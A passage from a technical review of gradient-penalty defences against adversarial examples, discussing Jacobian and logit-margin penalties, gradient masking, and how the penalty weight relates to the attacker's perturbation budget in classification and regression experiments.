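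This explanation does not cover the results at the top of the table. As h shrinks, the finite difference should approach the exact derivative, so the smallest steps should give results close to double backpropagation. Instead, the clean error at h = 0.0001 was three times as high. One possible cause is rounding, since the method subtracts two nearly equal losses and divides by a tiny number. Another possible cause is some difference between the two programs.

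### The gradient of the loss

The derivation of the penalty from the worst-case loss leads to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and this is what Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised, using its squared ℓ2 norm. Write z_k for the logit of class k (its score before the softmax), p_k for its probability, and y_k for a number that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Then

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

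The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, where each weight is the error in the corresponding predicted probability. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all the weights are close to zero, so the loss gradient is tiny even if the logits are very sensitive to the input.

Lyu and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it keeps the method from over-regularising images that the model already handles well. But a network can also be very confident about an image close to the decision boundary.

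### The Jacobian of the outputs

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the gradients of the logits directly. The Jacobian J has one row for each class, and the row for class k is the gradient of z_k with respect to the input. Its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all its entries:

$$\|J(x)\|_F^2=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\nabla_x z_k(x)\|_2^2$$

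The probabilities do not appear in this formula, so the penalty does not fade as the network becomes confident. Jakubovitz and Giryes justify it with an estimate of the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. If t is the correct class, the estimate is

$$d^*=\min_{k\neq t}\;\frac{|z_t-z_k|}{\|\nabla_x z_t-\nabla_x z_k\|_2}\;\ge\;\frac{\min_{k\neq t}|z_t-z_k|}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}$$

The cross-entropy term widens the gap between the logits, and the penalty shrinks the denominator. Both changes raise the lower bound on the estimated distance. The estimate treats the logits as linear, so curvature can make it wrong.

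A drawback is that the penalty needs the norms of K gradients, one for each class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. The cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko acts on the difference between every pair of logit gradients, so by Jakubovitz and Giryes's count it needs K(K − 1)/2 norms, or 499,500 for ImageNet. Jakubovitz and Giryes also save time by adding their penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training has finished. On MNIST this gave a clean accuracy of 98.44%, slightly better than the 98.35% they got with the penalty on from the start.

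The penalties were tested against DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats this until the label changes. On MNIST, the average perturbation needed to fool an undefended network was 20.7% of the image's ℓ2 norm. When each penalty was applied in a second phase of training, this rose to 24.0% for the cross-entropy gradient, 30.0% for the cross-Lipschitz penalty and 34.2% for the Jacobian. Clean accuracy fell in the same order, from 99.44% to 98.44%, so the Jacobian penalty may have done better partly because it was applied more strongly. Under JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels, the cross-entropy penalty did better than the Jacobian penalty on MNIST.

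### The gradient of the logit margin

Yu and colleagues penalised a single gradient that involves only two classes. Their training loss is

$$L_{\theta}(x)=L_{ce}+c\cdot L_{grad},\qquad L_{grad}=\Big\|\nabla_x\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i-z_t\Big)\Big\|$$

L_ce is the cross-entropy and c is the penalty weight. The expression in brackets is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is the negative of the logit margin and the same kind of loss as in Finlay and Oberman's bound. Yu and colleagues compute the penalty by double backpropagation. It needs only one gradient, so the computation it requires does not grow with the number of classes, unlike that for the full Jacobian.

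They give several reasons for using the logits. The gradient of their expression is the direction in which a wrong logit overtakes the correct one fastest, so it is the gradient that matters for misclassification. They argue that a penalty on the cross-entropy gradient acts on all input gradients without distinction and can interfere with training on the cross-entropy itself. They also say that the cross-entropy multiplies the wrong classes' terms by zero, which leaves changes in the wrong logits unconstrained.

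That last reason is not quite correct. Cross-entropy contains only the probability of the correct class, but the softmax computes this probability from all the logits, so the wrong logits enter the loss gradient with weights p_k, as in the sum above. These weights are nearly zero for a confident network, so the constraint can become too weak to matter.

Finlay and Oberman's bound shows that a small gradient is not enough to prevent every small perturbation from changing the classification, although Yu and colleagues claim that a near-zero gradient of their expression is enough. Their choice of logits still seems to have helped in practice, since on all three datasets they tried, their networks withstood multi-step attacks better than networks with a cross-entropy penalty.

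### Multiplying the weights by ten

The earlier linear classifier, with a margin of 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10, makes the difference concrete. Doubling its weights and bias lowered the loss gradient without moving the boundary. Other multiples also leave the boundary in place, but the two penalties respond to them very differently:

| Weights multiplied by | Clean loss | ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | ℓ1 norm of the margin gradient | Distance to the boundary |
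|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 1.19 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2·10⁻⁹ | 2·10⁻⁷ | 100 | 0.2 |

With weights ten times as large, the margin is 20 and the probability of the wrong class is about 2·10⁻⁹. Multiplying this by the new ‖w‖₁ of 100 gives a loss gradient of about 2·10⁻⁷. The clean loss and the penalty on its gradient are now both almost zero, as training intends, but the classifier is exactly as easy to attack as before.

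A classifier can't lower a penalty on the margin gradient by scaling up its weights, because multiplying the weights by ten also multiplies the penalty by ten. Dividing the weights by ten cuts the penalty from 10 to 1 without moving the boundary, but the cross-entropy term discourages this because the clean loss rises from 0.127 to 0.598. To lower both terms at once, the classifier has to increase the ratio of its margin to its gradient, which for a linear classifier is the distance to the boundary. The Jacobian penalty behaves the same way.

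Misclassified training images limit the inflation of the weights, because inflation increases their loss gradients. For an image with a margin of −2, multiplying the weights by ten raises the loss gradient from 8.8 to 100. This effect is weak for a large network that classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, as many do.

A finite difference with a long enough step can also detect the inflation, even though the exact gradient does not show that the decision boundary is near. For the classifier with tenfold weights, moving every input value by 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by only 0.00005, but moving every value by 0.3 carries the image across the boundary and raises the loss to 10.

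Finlay and Oberman's results for the squared ℓ2 penalty partly fit this picture. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation had an average size of 0.12. Exact double backpropagation raised it only to 0.13 with λ = 0.1 and 0.15 with λ = 1, while finite differences raised it to 0.63 and 0.81. This is probably because the loss gradient was already close to zero on most training images, so the exact penalty had little gradient to reduce. The example can't explain the whole difference, though, because the default finite-difference step of 0.01 was much shorter than the average distance to a successful attack.

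### Gradient masking

The classifier with tenfold weights would also look robust in a careless test, because of the rounding problem that Croce and Hein described. Its loss gradient can round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and FGSM then leaves the image unchanged at any budget. The gradient of the margin is 100, so an attack that uses the margin instead of the loss succeeds at any budget above 0.2.

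Defensive distillation, an early defence, masked gradients in a similar way by changing the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Finlay and Oberman explain why neither raising nor lowering the temperature helps. A very high temperature shrinks the gradients but also makes the probabilities nearly equal, which closes the gap between the correct class and the others. A very low temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, but the largest gradient then grows without limit. Yu and colleagues note that attackers defeated the defence by taking their gradients from the logits. Finlay and Oberman write that, after several failures of this kind, researchers greet any defence based on small gradients with "a healthy dose of skepticism".

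They therefore attacked their own models with PGD and three other methods. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a loss that takes account of the decision boundary, the Boundary attack does not use gradients, and the LogBarrier attack does not rely on local information around the clean image. They ran all four on 1,000 images per dataset and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found it for most images, so the gradients were still useful to the attack. Another attack did better on a significant portion of the images, so PGD alone would have overstated the robustness.

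They also used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes a vote among the resulting labels. The size of the majority determines a radius within which no ℓ2 perturbation can change the vote. At a radius of 0.25, the network trained with λ = 1 had a certified error of 47%, against 90% for an undefended network. Masked gradients can't produce this improvement, because the guarantee does not depend on gradients. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the network's own answer on a single image, so it supports the other tests but does not replace them.

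This is good evidence that the finite-difference penalty did more than hide the gradients, but weaker evidence about gradient penalties in general. Finlay and Oberman tested their own defence, and their exact ℓ2 penalty, the version closest to Ross and Doshi-Velez's, showed hardly any robustness, so there was little that could have been due to masking.

Another check for masking is to attack a network with images made to fool a different one. If the network's own gradients are misleading, these transferred attacks may succeed more often than direct ones. Ororbia and colleagues found the opposite. Their best single-task network on MNIST classified 94.3% of images correctly when FGSM with a budget of 0.1 had targeted an unregularised network, but 83.7% when it had targeted the penalised network itself. Yu and colleagues also found that transferred attacks did no better than direct ones, on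 both images and speech commands. Neither group used an attack that works without gradients, so their results rule out only the cruder forms of masking.

Yu and colleagues' tests also show that a one-step attack can overstate robustness even when gradients are not masked. At a budget of 3 units on CIFAR-10, a network with a cross-entropy penalty kept 19.1% accuracy under FGSM but only 2.6% under a ten-step attack that used the same loss. The gradients were informative enough for the longer attack to succeed, so the penalty had probably flattened the loss only near the clean image.

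## Whether the defender has to know the budget

Every gradient penalty needs a weight λ, and the derivation from the worst-case loss sets λ equal to the attacker's budget ε. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) wrote that most earlier defences implicitly assume the defender knows ε, and called this assumption "an integral part of the Gradient Regularization defense". They cited Lyu and colleagues, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, and kept the assumption in their own experiments to match earlier work.

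Nguyen and Raff studied regression, in which a network predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. They used gradient regularisation as a baseline for a defence of their own, and gave the claim about ε one sentence and no argument. It is still a natural reading of the derivation. Spelled out, the reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. The defender wants the lowest worst-case loss for perturbations of size up to ε.
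2. Over that distance, the loss is nearly a straight line.
3. The right penalty weight is therefore ε.
4. The defender therefore has to know ε.

Steps 2 and 3 are doubtful for deep networks, whose losses can curve substantially within the usual budgets. Even if both hold, step 4 is too strong. If the best weight is ε, knowing ε lets the defender set the weight without a search, but a defender who doesn't know it can still train with another weight, and may or may not lose much by doing so. The min-max objective requires a value of ε whatever method the defender uses to approximate it.

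Researchers who test a defence usually know the perturbation budget ε because they chose the attack, but a company that puts a classifier on the internet can only assume a value for it.

### How the three papers set the weight

The claim that the defender has to know the budget best fits the method of Lyu and colleagues. It moves each training image a distance σ, so σ is a perturbation size as well as a penalty weight, but they did not take its value from any attacker. For a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, they tried 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and settled on 1. They report choosing the layer sizes on validation data, and probably chose σ the same way. They then used σ = 1 for a stronger type of network without trying other values. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3072 values and an MNIST image 784, so for CIFAR-10 they multiplied σ by √(3072/784), which gives about 2. This scaling depends only on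 image size and keeps the average change per value constant.

With the ℓ∞ version of the method, a convolutional network did better at σ = 0.1 than at 0.25, the value Goodfellow and colleagues had found best for a network without convolutions. This suggests that σ is not simply the attacker's budget, which would not depend on the defender's architecture.

Lyu and colleagues did not match their robustness test to σ either. They used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3 per pixel, which on an MNIST image has an ℓ2 size of about 2.8 or 8.4, while σ was 1. This mismatch is not a flaw in itself, because noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size, but it is further evidence that σ did not come from a known threat.

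Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wanted to test the first-order theory, not to recommend a defence, so they did not need to choose a single regularisation weight. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture at many weights and attacked each with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. In separate experiments on the effect of image size, the attack budget was 0.08%, or about 0.2/255.

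They use ε for both the attack size and the penalty strength, which makes the paper easy to misread. They call this "an intrinsic duality", but also warn readers not to confuse the attack thresholds in their experiments with the regularisation strengths. The two remarks are compatible because the duality relates two ways of training, on attacked images and with a penalty, and the ε used in either need not match the size of an attack on the finished network. The warning comes from the version published in 2019, while Nguyen and Raff cited the 2018 preprint.

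Yu and colleagues give the claim the least support. They start from the same Taylor expansion but do not maximise it over a budget. Their penalty has a free coefficient c, which they adjust "so that it won't harm the training process". They do not give a value for c or relate it to ε, and they omit it from their weight-update formula. They tested one network per dataset at three attack sizes (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST; 3, 6 and 9 units on CIFAR-10), so c cannot have equalled all three.

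Yu and colleagues could not have taken c from the standard derivation, because it gives ε as the weight for the gradient of the training loss, and they penalise the gradient of the logit margin. In the earlier linear example, the margin gradient has the same ℓ1 norm as the weights, so with λ = ε this penalty would overstate the damage just as the ℓ1 weight penalty did.

Nguyen and Raff also departed from the derivation, which they noted would set the weight to 0.1, the radius of their attack. To make the baseline stronger, they drew candidate weights uniformly at random between 0.01 and 16 and kept the best, which was 2.9 on a malware dataset. Only about one in a hundred draws would land between 0.05 and 0.2, so the search hardly tested weights near the derived value.

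### Four places where a budget can enter

The perturbation budget ε can play a role in deriving the penalty, choosing its norm, tuning λ, or evaluating the finished network. Much of the disagreement about whether gradient regularisation needs ε comes from not distinguishing between these roles.

The derivation only suggests a value for λ. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues stayed closer to it than most. Their training loss for ImageNet is

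$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4}{255},\quad s=0.225$$

where s is the standard deviation by which they divide the pixel values. The ε in this formula is the budget of their main test, but the formula also contains two free multipliers. Dividing the whole expression by 0.8 does not move its minimum, and it leaves a penalty 1.5 times as strong as the derived one. In effect, they trained with the weight that the derivation gives for a budget of 6/255.

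A defender can know the norm of an attack without knowing its budget. For example, a defender who expects an attacker to change every pixel slightly may choose the ℓ1 penalty without knowing how large the changes will be. A wrong choice of norm may also matter less than the theory suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues were surprised to find that ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. In their networks, the two norms of the gradient were nearly proportional, so a penalty on one also lowered the other. Yu and colleagues seem to have penalised the ℓ2 norm, although their attacks had ℓ∞ budgets.

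Even when the penalty weight λ is a free parameter, gradient regularisation usually still depends on ε through tuning. A defender who tunes λ on attacked validation data has to choose an ε for the attack. Nguyen and Raff, for example, picked the value that gave the lowest error under PGD with a radius of 0.1, and would probably have picked a different one had they tuned against a radius of 0.01 or 1. Their own defence depends on ε in the same way. Its final training loss contains no ε, since it samples perturbations within a radius that depends on the distance to the nearest training example, but they tuned its parameters against the same attack.

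The reply does not cover a defender who chooses λ by deciding how much clean accuracy to give up, for example by taking the largest penalty that lowers it by no more than one percentage point. The remark by Yu and colleagues about not harming the training process suggests such a rule. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.4% on MNIST and from 87.0% to 84.6% on speech commands. (Their table shows a rise on CIFAR-10, from 75.3% to 78.8%, but their text seems to give 78.8% as the accuracy of the undefended network.) A defender who follows such a rule doesn't need to know ε, but can't tell in advance how large an attack the network will withstand.

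The defender can also tune the regularisation weight against the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, which Finlay and Oberman measured. This requires a norm but no radius, though the defender still has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for a larger average size. Tuning on clean images alone, as Lyu and colleagues probably did, also avoids the budget, but it finds the weight that generalises best, and there is no particular reason to expect that weight to be the most robust.

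Measuring robust accuracy always requires a budget. But attacks do not change a finished network, so researchers can test it at as many budgets as they like. Evaluation becomes tuning once somebody uses the results to choose between networks. For example, Finlay and Oberman's most robust models in the ℓ2 norm, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, had λ = 1. An engineer who copies this value because of those results has in effect tuned λ on Finlay and Oberman's attacks.

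### Converting a budget into a penalty weight

Even when the defender knows the budget, the number to use in the derivation depends on the norm and on the units of the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues convert an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓp budget by multiplying it by d^(1/p), where d is the number of values in the input. They show that this scaling keeps the average ratio of the image's ℓ2 size to the perturbation's constant across norms and image sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 becomes an ℓ2 budget of 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74.

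The two budgets still allow different attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, an attacker could change three values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest of the image unchanged, because that change has an ℓ2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, when values are scaled to [0, 1]. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 could not do this, because it can change each value by at most 8.

The penalties differ in the same way. Since ‖g‖₁ is at most √d‖g‖₂, the converted ℓ2 penalty is at least as large as the ℓ1 penalty it replaces. They are equal if every entry of the gradient has the same magnitude. If only one entry in a hundred is nonzero, and the nonzero entries have equal magnitudes, the ℓ2 penalty is ten times as large.

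Units matter because most training programs rescale the pixels. Dividing every input value by a standard deviation s divides the budget by s and multiplies the gradient by s. The product of the two, which is the estimated rise in the loss, stays the same only if the defender converts the budget as well. For 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with s = 0.2, the conversions are:

| Units of the input | ℓ∞ budget | Corresponding ℓ2 budget |
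|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 443 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0314 | 1.74 |
| 0 to 1, divided by 0.2 | 0.157 | 8.69 |

A defender who enters 0.0314 (8/255) into a program that divides its inputs by 0.2 gets a penalty five times too weak, which is correct only for a budget of 1.6/255. This mistake is easy to make when working from published numbers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give their attack sizes as a share of the pixel range but their regularisation strengths in normalised units, and tell readers to multiply the strengths by 0.2 to compare them. For their 0.5% attack, the derivation gives a penalty weight of 0.005/0.2, or 0.025, in normalised units. They set the penalty weight to ε/2, where ε is the regularisation strength, so the matching strength is 0.05.

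### The budget in adversarial training

Adversarial training depends on ε more directly than gradient regularisation does. It generates new attacks within the budget ε throughout training, so the defender must set ε before training starts. With double backpropagation, the defender must also choose λ, the weight on the gradient penalty, in advance, but doesn't have to interpret it as the size of an attack.

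In practice the difference is smaller, because a defender can also tune the ε of adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the attack size used in adversarial training just as they varied the weights of the gradient penalties, and tested the resulting networks against the same 0.5% attack.

A wrong assumed budget can also affect adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared their network with one trained on attacks of 4/255. They acknowledge that adversarial training with a smaller ε might have had a larger lead at test budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. The dependence on ε that Nguyen and Raff describe is therefore no reason to prefer adversarial training.

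Adversarial training has the advantage of an ε that is easier to interpret than gradient regularisation's λ. A network trained on attacks of 4/255 has at least been exposed to perturbations of that size, but someone who sets λ = 1 has to test the network to learn what size of attack it is likely to withstand.

### Whether attackers keep to a budget

Step 1 of the argument assumes an attacker whose perturbations stay within a norm budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that this describes any realistic attacker. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may add a perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most ε. Few of these papers discussed at length who would attack this way, and Gilmer and colleagues knew of none that used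 the rules to secure a real system.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers and asked what each one could submit. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past automatic copyright detection, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. They could not find a compelling case in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. Many attackers would benefit from subtlety, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one.

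A common example in the literature is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

Malware is a harder case to dismiss, because the attackers are real and determined. Nguyen and Raff included a dataset of executable files, each described by 482 features of its behaviour, and let the attacker move every feature by up to 0.1 in normalised units. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves to small changes in the defender's features. Attackers can rewrite the code however they like, as long as the program still does its job. Features altered within the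 0.1 budget also may not match any working program. There is therefore no true ε for the defender to find out for attackers like these.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest basing the budget on human perception instead, with the norm measuring how sensitive people are to changes in an image and ε marking the threshold of that sensitivity. A defender could then measure ε in an experiment on human vision, without knowing anything about the attacker. The researchers admit that this requires a norm that reflects human perception, and that finding one would be a separate project.

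Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an ℓp norm can measure whether people would notice a change to an image. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but along a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixel values by 255 units, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Raising ε enough to cover the shift would also admit images that look obviously different. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for differences.

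The best argument for fixed budgets is that they make robustness measurable. If a perturbation is small enough to leave the true label unchanged, a program can count a network's errors without anyone relabelling the attacked images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues value AutoAttack as a public benchmark partly because it needs no tuning. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* makes the same point less flatteringly, arguing that researchers like these attacks because one short equation defines them and they require no domain knowledge.

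Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, designed a contest that shows how dropping the budget makes defences harder to evaluate. Defenders would submit classifiers that label an image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers could use any image that clearly showed one or the other, and a single confident mistake would break the defence. Such an image need not be close to any labelled photograph, so human judges would have to look at every attack, and it would count only if they all agreed on the label. To keep this review manageable, the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day. They also chose a task with only two classes, on which people could agree about almost any image.

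An attacker who can submit any image can also submit a slightly perturbed one, so a network that fails a test with a budget of 4/255 will fail against that attacker too. Passing the test shows much less, because protection against small changes to all the pixels does not protect a network against small rotations, as Brown and colleagues note. Such protection may also reduce ordinary accuracy, and Gilmer and colleagues question whether anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists imperceptible perturbations but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs.

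Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers may have good reasons unrelated to security to keep studying small perturbations. In a closing passage that Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019) reproduces, they write that the errors adversaries find this way "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". Someone who uses gradient regularisation for this purpose can choose λ by its effect on ordinary errors, without assuming an attacker.

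## Why the best penalty weight can differ from the budget

If a defender knows the attacker's budget ε exactly and the attacker keeps to it, the standard derivation gives a penalty weight of λ = ε, but another weight may still produce a more robust model. In one experiment by Nguyen and Raff, the best weight was 29 times the budget.

### Six regression targets and a known budget

Nguyen and Raff trained networks to predict six quantities from five public datasets. The smallest, used to predict house prices in Boston, has 506 rows with 13 features. The largest is a malware dataset of 107,856 executable files, for which the network predicts a risk score between 0 and 1. The other targets are the number of murders in a community, the position of a CT slice along the body, and the wear of the compressor and the turbine in a simulated ship's engine.

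Each network had one hidden layer, with as many units as input features. The attacker could move every normalised feature by up to 0.1, either in one step with FGSM or in ten steps of 0.025 with PGD. The penalty was on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient of the squared error. Nguyen and Raff used the best weight from a random search between 0.01 and 16, rather than the derived weight of 0.1. They ran this search against PGD at the same radius as in the final test, so the defender knew ε exactly.

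They then trained each network six times from different random starting weights. The table gives the average squared errors on test data.

| Target | No defence, no attack | No defence, PGD | Gradient penalty, no attack | Gradient penalty, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 13.2 | 37.3 |
| Murders | 1,840 | 2,010 | 1,760 | 1,910 |
| CT slice position | 94.1 | 522 | 102 | 376 |
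| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.072 | 0.157 |
| Compressor wear | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00036 | 0.0142 |
| Turbine wear | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00015 | 0.0133 |

The penalty helped most on the malware data, where a weight of 2.9 halved the error under PGD. A network that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25 under any attack. The undefended network's error was above 0.25, and the penalty brought it below that level. The penalty also cut the error by about a quarter on house prices and CT slices. On murders and compressor wear the improvement was smaller than the variation between the six runs, and on turbine wear there was none.

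Nguyen and Raff attribute the malware result to letting the weight exceed the budget. This is plausible, but readers cannot tell how much the larger weight reduced the error, because they do not report the error at λ = 0.1 and their search hardly tested weights that small. They give the chosen weight only for this dataset.

The malware result is also odd because the penalised networks had a lower error under PGD (0.157) than under FGSM (0.169), although PGD is normally the stronger attack. For every other dataset and defence in the comparison, the error under PGD was at least as high as under FGSM. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but it could be a sign of gradient masking. Malware was the only dataset for which the network's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. A network can lower a heavy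 gradient penalty by moving its outputs to the flat ends. Nguyen and Raff did not try a gradient-free attack, so the true worst-case error may be higher than either figure.

### What the penalty omits under squared error

Nguyen and Raff do not explain why a weight so far above the budget should work. A linear model suggests one mechanism, which they did not test. Let the prediction be w·x + b, let the residual r be the target minus the prediction, and let the loss be r². An ℓ∞ attacker can move the prediction by ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, and will move it away from the target. As Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove, the worst loss is exactly (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)². The attack therefore raises the loss by

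$$2|r|\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$$

The input gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 2|r|‖w‖₁. With λ = ε, the penalty equals the first term of this expression and omits the second. To equal the whole rise, the weight has to be

$$\lambda=\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1}{2|r|}$$

With ε = 0.1, ‖w‖₁ = 5 and |r| = 0.1, the clean loss is 0.01, the worst loss is 0.36, and the matching weight is 0.35. The matching weight would be 0.125 with a residual of 1, and 2.6 with a residual of 0.01. It grows as the model fits an example better, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the attacker can still move the prediction by 0.5. The earlier logistic example behaves similarly, with a matching weight of about 0.995 at ε = 0.3, more than three times the budget.

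For a rough check of the formula against the table, the square root of the undefended network's clean error can serve as a typical residual, and the square root of its PGD error as the residual after the attack. For malware these are 0.26 and 0.57, which give a matching weight of 0.16. This is above the budget but far below 2.9, which would require a residual of about 0.006. Residuals may have been smaller on the training data, where the penalty acts, than on the test data, but Nguyen and Raff do not report them.

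The estimate is highest for compressor wear (0.41) and turbine wear (0.54), where the penalty achieved little. So the omitted term is a reason to set the penalty weight above ε, but it probably explains only a small part of the malware result.

### Why no single weight is right

Matching the worst-case loss at one point does not give the best weight for training, because training follows the derivatives of the loss and not its value. In the linear example, the loss after an attack depends on two things that training can change, the size of the weights ‖w‖₁ and the residual |r|. The penalty has the right value at λ = 0.35. To push the weights down as hard as the true worst-case loss does, λ would have to be 0.6:

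$$2\lambda|r| = 2\varepsilon|r|+2\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1}{|r|}=0.6$$

The penalty puts the right pressure on the residual only when λ is 0.1, which equals ε. A defender who raises λ to 0.6 to get smaller weights therefore also pushes the residual down six times too hard. No single λ reproduces training on the worst case, even for this simple model.

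A linear model with more features than training examples can usually fit the training data perfectly, in infinitely many ways. A perfect fit makes every residual zero, so every gradient of the squared error is also zero, and the penalised loss is zero whatever λ is. An attacker can do far more damage to a perfect fit with very large weights than to one with small weights, but both have the same penalised loss.

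Adversarial training does distinguish between these fits. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm of w is optimal for every training budget up to a threshold computed from the data. Below that threshold, a defender gains nothing from knowing ε more precisely. Once the budget is large enough, the best linear model has all its weights at zero, so its prediction doesn't depend on the input.

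The best weight could also be smaller than the budget. Nguyen and Raff point out that in regression the correct answer usually changes with the input, so a penalty that makes the network less sensitive to the input than the correct answer is will force it to underfit. Their attack model assumes that moving a feature by 0.1 leaves the correct answer unchanged, which they concede is "not absolutely true". How much a penalty can reduce the network's sensitivity without harm depends on the data and can't be inferred from ε.

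Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) also let the training budget differ from the attacker's in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, which studies linear classifiers, and they call the training budget a "tunable parameter". One of their cases has two classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds of equal size, with each centre one unit from the midpoint between them. For ℓ2 attacks with a budget between 0 and 1, they prove that any training budget between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest possible robust error as the amount of data per dimension grows without limit. This makes sense because the same flat boundary is the most robust one at every budget. In this case, the choice of training budget within that range matters only when data is limited.

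In its calculations, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) tunes the training budget and the weight of a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) together to minimise the error of interest, without requiring the training budget to match the attack's. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied which norm of the weights to penalise during adversarial training. They found that, when data is scarce, this choice matters more as the perturbations grow.

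These three papers make it less surprising that the best λ might differ from ε, since a defender with limited data uses regularisation partly to compensate for the missing data. However, none of them tests a gradient penalty on a deep network.

### Gradients on training and test images

A defender penalises gradients on the training images, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that these can differ greatly from the gradients on new images, which an attacker perturbs. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, applied adversarial training of various strengths, and tracked the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. After about 50 passes through the data, the norm kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images.

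The gap also grew with image size. On the training images, the gradient norm became independent of the number of input values d, even without regularisation. On the test images it grew like √d, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove it does before training. In the simplest case, a single unit connected to all d inputs, the usual starting weights have an average size of about 1/√d, so their absolute values add up to about √d. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples d and doubles the norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to their initial gradients unless the regularisation is very strong.

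This gives a second possible reason to set λ above ε. If gradients on new images are three times as large as on training images, a penalty with λ = ε accounts for only a third of the first-order damage an attacker can do to new images. A larger weight might compensate, but this is an inference, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not look for the weight that best closes the gap. A larger penalty would also still act only on the training images. The remedies the paper discusses are more training data and network designs that constrain the gradients more.

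The best λ may well also be different for a defender who stops training early. Without strong regularisation, the cross-entropy on test images started to rise after 40 to 50 passes, and the networks' vulnerability rose with it, even though the error rate kept falling. Stopping at the lowest cross-entropy reduced accuracy a little but made the networks much less vulnerable.

In the same experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the average rise in the loss under PGD by the size of the attack. The result, the average slope between an image and its attacked version, was about twice the gradient norm at the image itself, which indicates that the loss is curved. The straight-line estimate therefore missed about half the rise in the loss, even though the attack budget ε was only about a fortieth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. On these images, a weight of about 2ε would match the average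 rise. Raising λ can correct an error like this if it is about the same for every image. If the error varies a lot, any single λ will be too large for some images and too small for others.

### Local linearity regularisation

A defender can instead penalise the curvature itself. Qin and colleagues measure how wrong the straight-line estimate can be within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big|$$

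No perturbation δ within the budget can then change the loss by more than |δ·∇ₓL| + γ. Their method, local linearity regularisation, penalises both parts:

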